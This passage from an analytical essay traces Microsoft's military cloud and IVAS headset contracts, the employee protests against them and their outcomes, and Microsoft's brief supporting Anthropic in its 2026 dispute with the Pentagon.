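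According to Weiss (2019), Microsoft had also declined to install facial recognition in the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rates as not free, but had sold it to an American prison. All of this comes from Smith, who did not name the agency, so outsiders cannot easily check the details.

The foreign refusal fits Nadella's principle because the government there was not democratic. The Californian one fits only if the principle has an exception for products that do not work well enough. That exception is sensible, but it cannot explain why Microsoft later withheld facial recognition from democratic institutions. In June 2020, Smith announced that the company would not sell it to American police departments until the country had a national law on it "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

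In November 2018, Smith had called for federal regulation of both autonomous weapons and facial recognition, yet he never set a similar condition for the military. Eight months after the announcement about the police, he recommended IVAS to the Senate partly because it could recognise the faces of hostages. The two positions are compatible, because identifying hostages during a rescue is very different from scanning every driver the police stop. But drawing that distinction means judging a technology by its use, not by whether voters elected the customer. Microsoft applied the same test in 2025, when it restricted services to an Israeli military unit. The employees had also asked for technology to be judged by its use, but they wanted a stricter standard and someone outside the company to enforce it.

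### The brief in Anthropic's case

When Anthropic kept its two restrictions, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, a label that bars a company from defence work on national security grounds. Anthropic sued the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, on 9 March 2026. The next day Microsoft submitted a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order.

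Microsoft (2026) repeated almost word for word the first conviction from Smith's 2018 post, that the country's defenders should have "access to the Nation's best technology, including from Microsoft". It also wrote that AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or put the country in a position where machines could start a war on their own.

The two statements do not contradict each other, because a company can supply an army while believing that some uses of its products are wrong. They are harder to reconcile with Smith's "Full stop", but Microsoft did not say that it would refuse to sell for those uses. It said that its position was consistent with the law and that the government respected it, so the limits might not restrict the Pentagon at all.

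GeekWire's report that Microsoft had aligned itself with Anthropic on both disputed points overstates their agreement on weapons. A drone that chose its own targets in a war begun by humans would break Anthropic's rule against lethal autonomous warfare, but it would not have started the war. Smith had also written in 2018 that no military wanted to discover that machines had started a war.

Microsoft also had a lot of money at stake. Four months earlier it had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which would spend at least $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The day before the filing, Microsoft had launched a product built on Claude. It had also put Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the military, and most of the brief concerned the cost and confusion of removing that technology at once. The brief is therefore weak evidence of ethical conviction. Still, Microsoft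 took a risk by opposing the White House in public, while Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, had not yet commented on the case.

The courts have since disagreed. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in which Microsoft filed its brief, sided with Anthropic on 26 March and again on 27 August, the second time on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and called the measures "illegal and baseless", but said the department was free to choose its AI vendor. Anthropic had brought a parallel case under a different statute in the D.C. Circuit appeals court. That court upheld the Pentagon's label by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

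The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks. This resembles Nadella's argument, but the judges were deciding whether the government may exclude a vendor whose terms it rejects. Neither court ruled that a company must sell to the military without conditions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

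## What became of the contracts and the demands

Microsoft won JEDI, but the Pentagon cancelled it in July 2021. The company spent more than six years on IVAS, the Army's HoloLens project, before the Army ended production in April 2025. The protesting employees had wanted Microsoft out of both projects and eventually got much of what they asked for, but the officially recorded reasons were quite different from their objections.

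### JEDI and its replacement

The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft in October 2019, and Amazon sued the following month. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), Amazon argued that the Pentagon had made "egregious" errors in comparing the technical proposals. Amazon also alleged that President Trump had intervened improperly, in part because its founder, Jeff Bezos, owned The Washington Post. On 13 February 2020 the Court of Federal Claims temporarily barred the Pentagon from proceeding with the contract.

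Nobody established whether Trump had influenced the award. In April 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general found no evidence that the White House had intervened, and concluded that the staff who chose Microsoft had not been pressured. But the office could not review the matter fully because the White House claimed "presidential communications privilege" (Windows Central, *Pentagon IG says Microsoft JEDI contract awarded fairly, but review not definitive*). The Pentagon reassessed the bids and chose Microsoft again that September (GovCon Wire, *Pentagon Upholds JEDI Cloud Contract Award to Microsoft*, 2020). In April 2021 Judge Patricia Campbell-Smith refused to dismiss Amazon's claim of political interference, but did not rule on whether it was true (Federal News Network, *Court keeps Amazon’s JEDI challenge intact, dealing blow to DoD, Microsoft*).

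The Pentagon cancelled the JEDI contract on 6 July 2021. The Department of Defense's *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract* explained that its requirements had changed, that the industry had advanced, and that users now wanted several clouds. The department's acting chief information officer, John Sherman, told reporters that "the landscape has evolved" during the long legal fight with Amazon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DoD ends $10 billion deal with Microsoft for new cloud contract*. The lawsuit therefore mattered at least by delaying JEDI until the plan looked out of date. The Pentagon may also have wanted to escape the case, but Sherman did not say so.

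In the same announcement, the Pentagon said it still needed commercial cloud services at all three levels of classification, partly for AI and for a project to connect forces across the military. It planned to buy them from several suppliers through a new contract, the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability (JWCC). At first it thought only Microsoft and Amazon could do the work, but in December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share up to $9 billion (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*).

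JWCC has brought Microsoft far less than JEDI might have. By September 2026 the Pentagon had committed about $1 billion under the contract, including $564 million to Amazon and $291 million to Microsoft, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). Microsoft's share is about 3% of JEDI's $10 billion maximum, although JEDI might never have reached that maximum. Perez's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* gives a much larger figure, more than $3.9 billion, but it counts the total value of orders rather than money already committed.

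In September 2026 the Pentagon invited large American cloud companies to bid for a successor contract that may be bigger, worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years, with offers due on 6 October. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) describes the contract's aims, which include AI, advanced data analysis and computing at the "tactical edge", close to the fighting, where connections may be poor or jammed. The employees objected to JEDI because even a general cloud would make the military more lethal, and that objection applies at least as well to this contract.

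### IVAS: from production to storage

In March 2021 the Army moved from prototypes to production and signed an agreement with Microsoft worth up to $21.88 billion over ten years. Some later accounts, including the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025) and Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*, date this sum to November 2018. This makes the $479 million deal that employees protested look about 46 times larger than it was.

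In April 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army had not defined what level of acceptance by soldiers would make the headset a success. Without that measure, the inspector general wrote, the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use.

The tests that year justified the warning. Soldiers wearing IVAS 1.0, a headset meant to make them more lethal, hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly than they did with their existing equipment, according to Task & Purpose. Some felt disoriented or had headaches, nausea, and eye and neck strain. These results weaken Smith's argument that soldiers deserved the best technology, since in this case they already had something better. They do not refute the employees' argument, which was about what Microsoft had set out to build.

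The Army bought the headsets anyway:

| Version | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | About 5,000, bought in 2022 | Poor results in tests; put in storage |
| 1.1 | About 5,000, bought in 2023 | No operational test; put in storage |
| 1.2 | Over 400 prototypes | Used to design a successor, and on the Mexican border |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, blamed the way the Army ran the programme. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Army had started production with little evidence from realistic tests that the headset met soldiers' needs. The programme collected soldiers' feedback but did not adequately use it to improve the design. Carmen Malone, an assistant inspector general at the Pentagon, told a House hearing in June 2026 that fast-changing requirements had led the Army to adopt "immature technologies",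 which caused redesigns and delays.

GAO and the Army disagreed about whether Microsoft had fixed the headset by version 1.2. GAO found that it still performed poorly in low light and put too much weight on the helmet. An Army spokesperson, Ellen Lovett, told Task & Purpose that the low-light sensor and reliability had improved sufficiently, but that the prototypes were "unaffordable to produce at scale". The Army had asked Congress for $255 million to buy 3,162 of them, or about $81,000 each. It cancelled a further assessment with soldiers, planned for April 2025, that might have settled the question.

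Microsoft stopped making the commercial HoloLens 2 in 2024, and in February 2025 it asked the Army to transfer the IVAS contract to Anduril, according to DOT&E. The Army agreed in April, ended testing and production, and started a successor called Soldier Borne Mission Command. It has awarded prototype contracts for the new program to Anduril ($159 million) and a start-up called Rivet ($195 million).

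GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) estimated the cost of IVAS at $1.8 billion, about 8% of the maximum set in 2021. Nearly 10,000 headsets would go into storage, though the Army might use some for testing. In its July report, GAO called the headsets obsolete and said the Army had found that they performed no better than existing equipment.

Soldiers did use IVAS outside tests. In August 2025, soldiers told Task & Purpose that they were wearing the headsets on patrols with border agents at the Mexican border, and the Army later confirmed that version 1.2 had a role in that mission. Microsoft was no longer the main contractor by then. Employees had opposed the product as a weapon of war, but its first known operational use was alongside immigration enforcement, the subject of their first protest in June 2018.

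### The three demands

The employees' first demand was that Microsoft cancel the IVAS contract. Microsoft refused, finished the prototypes, and accepted the far larger production agreement two years after the letter. It later gave up the contract but handed the work to Anduril. According to Army Times, Anduril has promoted its successor headset as drawing on 260,000 hours of soldiers' feedback from IVAS. Microsoft also kept a role in IVAS, because the two companies agreed in 2025 that Anduril would use Azure as its preferred cloud for the program.

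Microsoft also did not meet the second demand, that it publicly commit to stop developing weapons technologies. It could not have kept such a promise while building IVAS. The acceptable use policy for its online services forbids customers to break the law or violate other people's rights. It also restricts uses in which a failure of the service could kill or injure someone, but this does not cover deaths caused by a targeting system working as intended. The policy governs how customers use Microsoft's services, but the employees wanted to limit what Microsoft itself would make.

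Since 2019, Microsoft has accepted narrower limits than the employees demanded, such as those on police facial recognition and mass surveillance. None of these limits would prevent a company from building a headset linked to a rifle sight.

Microsoft never created the external ethics board that the third demand called for. The Office of Responsible AI, which took over Aether's reviews of sensitive uses, reports to Microsoft's management.

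### What the protests changed

JEDI ended because of a lawsuit and a change of plan, and IVAS because of poor performance and high cost, so the protests do not explain the end of either contract. Engineers' reluctance could conceivably have slowed IVAS, but GAO's findings show no sign of this, and according to Smith the whole team had volunteered.

The protests had a clearer effect on what Microsoft said. Smith and Nadella gave their reasons publicly, and the company publicly offered to let objectors look for other work. This helped staff who wanted to know where they stood. The public statements may also have made it harder for Microsoft to change course, since its leaders had now promised the military their support in front of customers and the press.

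Surveys suggest that the signers held a minority view, but not a rare one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 American AI professionals for a study published in 2020. Most were positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense, and they were more willing when the work had a humanitarian purpose. In 2022, the research organisation RAND published a larger survey of software engineers, who were also broadly comfortable with military AI. But about a third of the respondents from three large technology companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses.

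The first survey was small, both are several years old, and neither measured opinion about IVAS. Still, their results fit the distinction the employees drew in February 2019 between ordinary military business and helping people kill. They also suggest that more people at Microsoft were uneasy about lethal work than the 250 who signed, even if most of the staff would have rejected a ban on it.

### Why Google gave way

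At Google, employees had won in 2018 much of what Microsoft's employees were asking for. Several differences between the companies could explain this.

The most obvious explanation for the different outcomes at Google and Microsoft is the number of people who protested. Thousands signed the Google letter, compared with 250 at Microsoft, which had more employees. A company can replace 250 unhappy people, or wait for them to leave, much more easily than several thousand. The numbers probably mattered, but Google's managers also had an easier decision to make.

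Google could leave Maven by not renewing a contract, but Microsoft had signed the IVAS agreement only three months before the February letter, so cancelling would have meant abandoning a customer mid-project. The JEDI letter appeared on the day bids were due, after months of work on them, and an earlier letter might have had a better chance of succeeding.

Microsoft also had more to lose than Google because it had long supplied the American military. If it had refused one contract on ethical grounds, officials might have wondered which service it would withdraw next. Google was still trying to enter this market and could give up Maven without endangering much existing business. Microsoft's existing military business seems at least as important as the number of signatures, because it would have made the company's leaders reluctant to give up a contract even if the protest had been larger.

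Google's withdrawal from JEDI is weaker evidence of employee power than its withdrawal from Maven, because Google gave up little by not bidding on a contract it could not completely fulfil. Google said it was unsure whether the work would fit its AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract* also mentions missing clearances and pressure from employees.

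Google's later decisions suggest that the missing certifications mattered a good deal. In 2022 it accepted a place on JWCC, which served much the same purpose as JEDI, and the Department of the Navy has since ordered cloud services from it under that contract. The change to several suppliers may also have made the work more attractive. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its principles. Its employees had stopped its work on one project but had not permanently changed its policy. A win for Microsoft's employees in 2019 might not have lasted either, since management can later withdraw a policy it adopted under pressure.

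### The campaign over the Israeli military

The closest Microsoft has come to giving in to a staff protest over military work was in 2025, when a group of current and former employees called No Azure for Apartheid wanted it to end its contracts with the Israeli military. Its members were more disruptive than the letter writers of 2018 and 2019. They interrupted the company's fiftieth anniversary event in April 2025 and a speech by Nadella in May, and in August some of them occupied Smith's office. Microsoft dismissed several employees over these protests, including four in late August, and said they had broken company rules.

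In May, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered a new review and hired an outside law firm to help. On 25 September, Smith announced that the evidence supported parts of the report and that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

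Smith's reason was that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and its terms of service forbid such use. He credited The Guardian's reporting with revealing information that Microsoft could not obtain itself, because it does not look at its customers' data. The company had instead examined its own business records, such as its accounts and internal messages.

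It is hard to say how much the employees contributed to the decision. It came soon after their most disruptive protests, and they had helped keep public attention on the issue. But Microsoft had resisted them for more than a year and acted only after journalists produced evidence that a customer was breaking an existing rule. The 2019 letter could not cite such a rule, since nothing in Microsoft's policies forbade a combat headset and the Army was using IVAS as Microsoft intended.

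The review also fell short of the external oversight that employees had asked for in 2019. Microsoft chose the law firm, decided what it should investigate, and kept the final decision. It disabled only particular services for one unit and kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, which the campaigners had wanted it to end.
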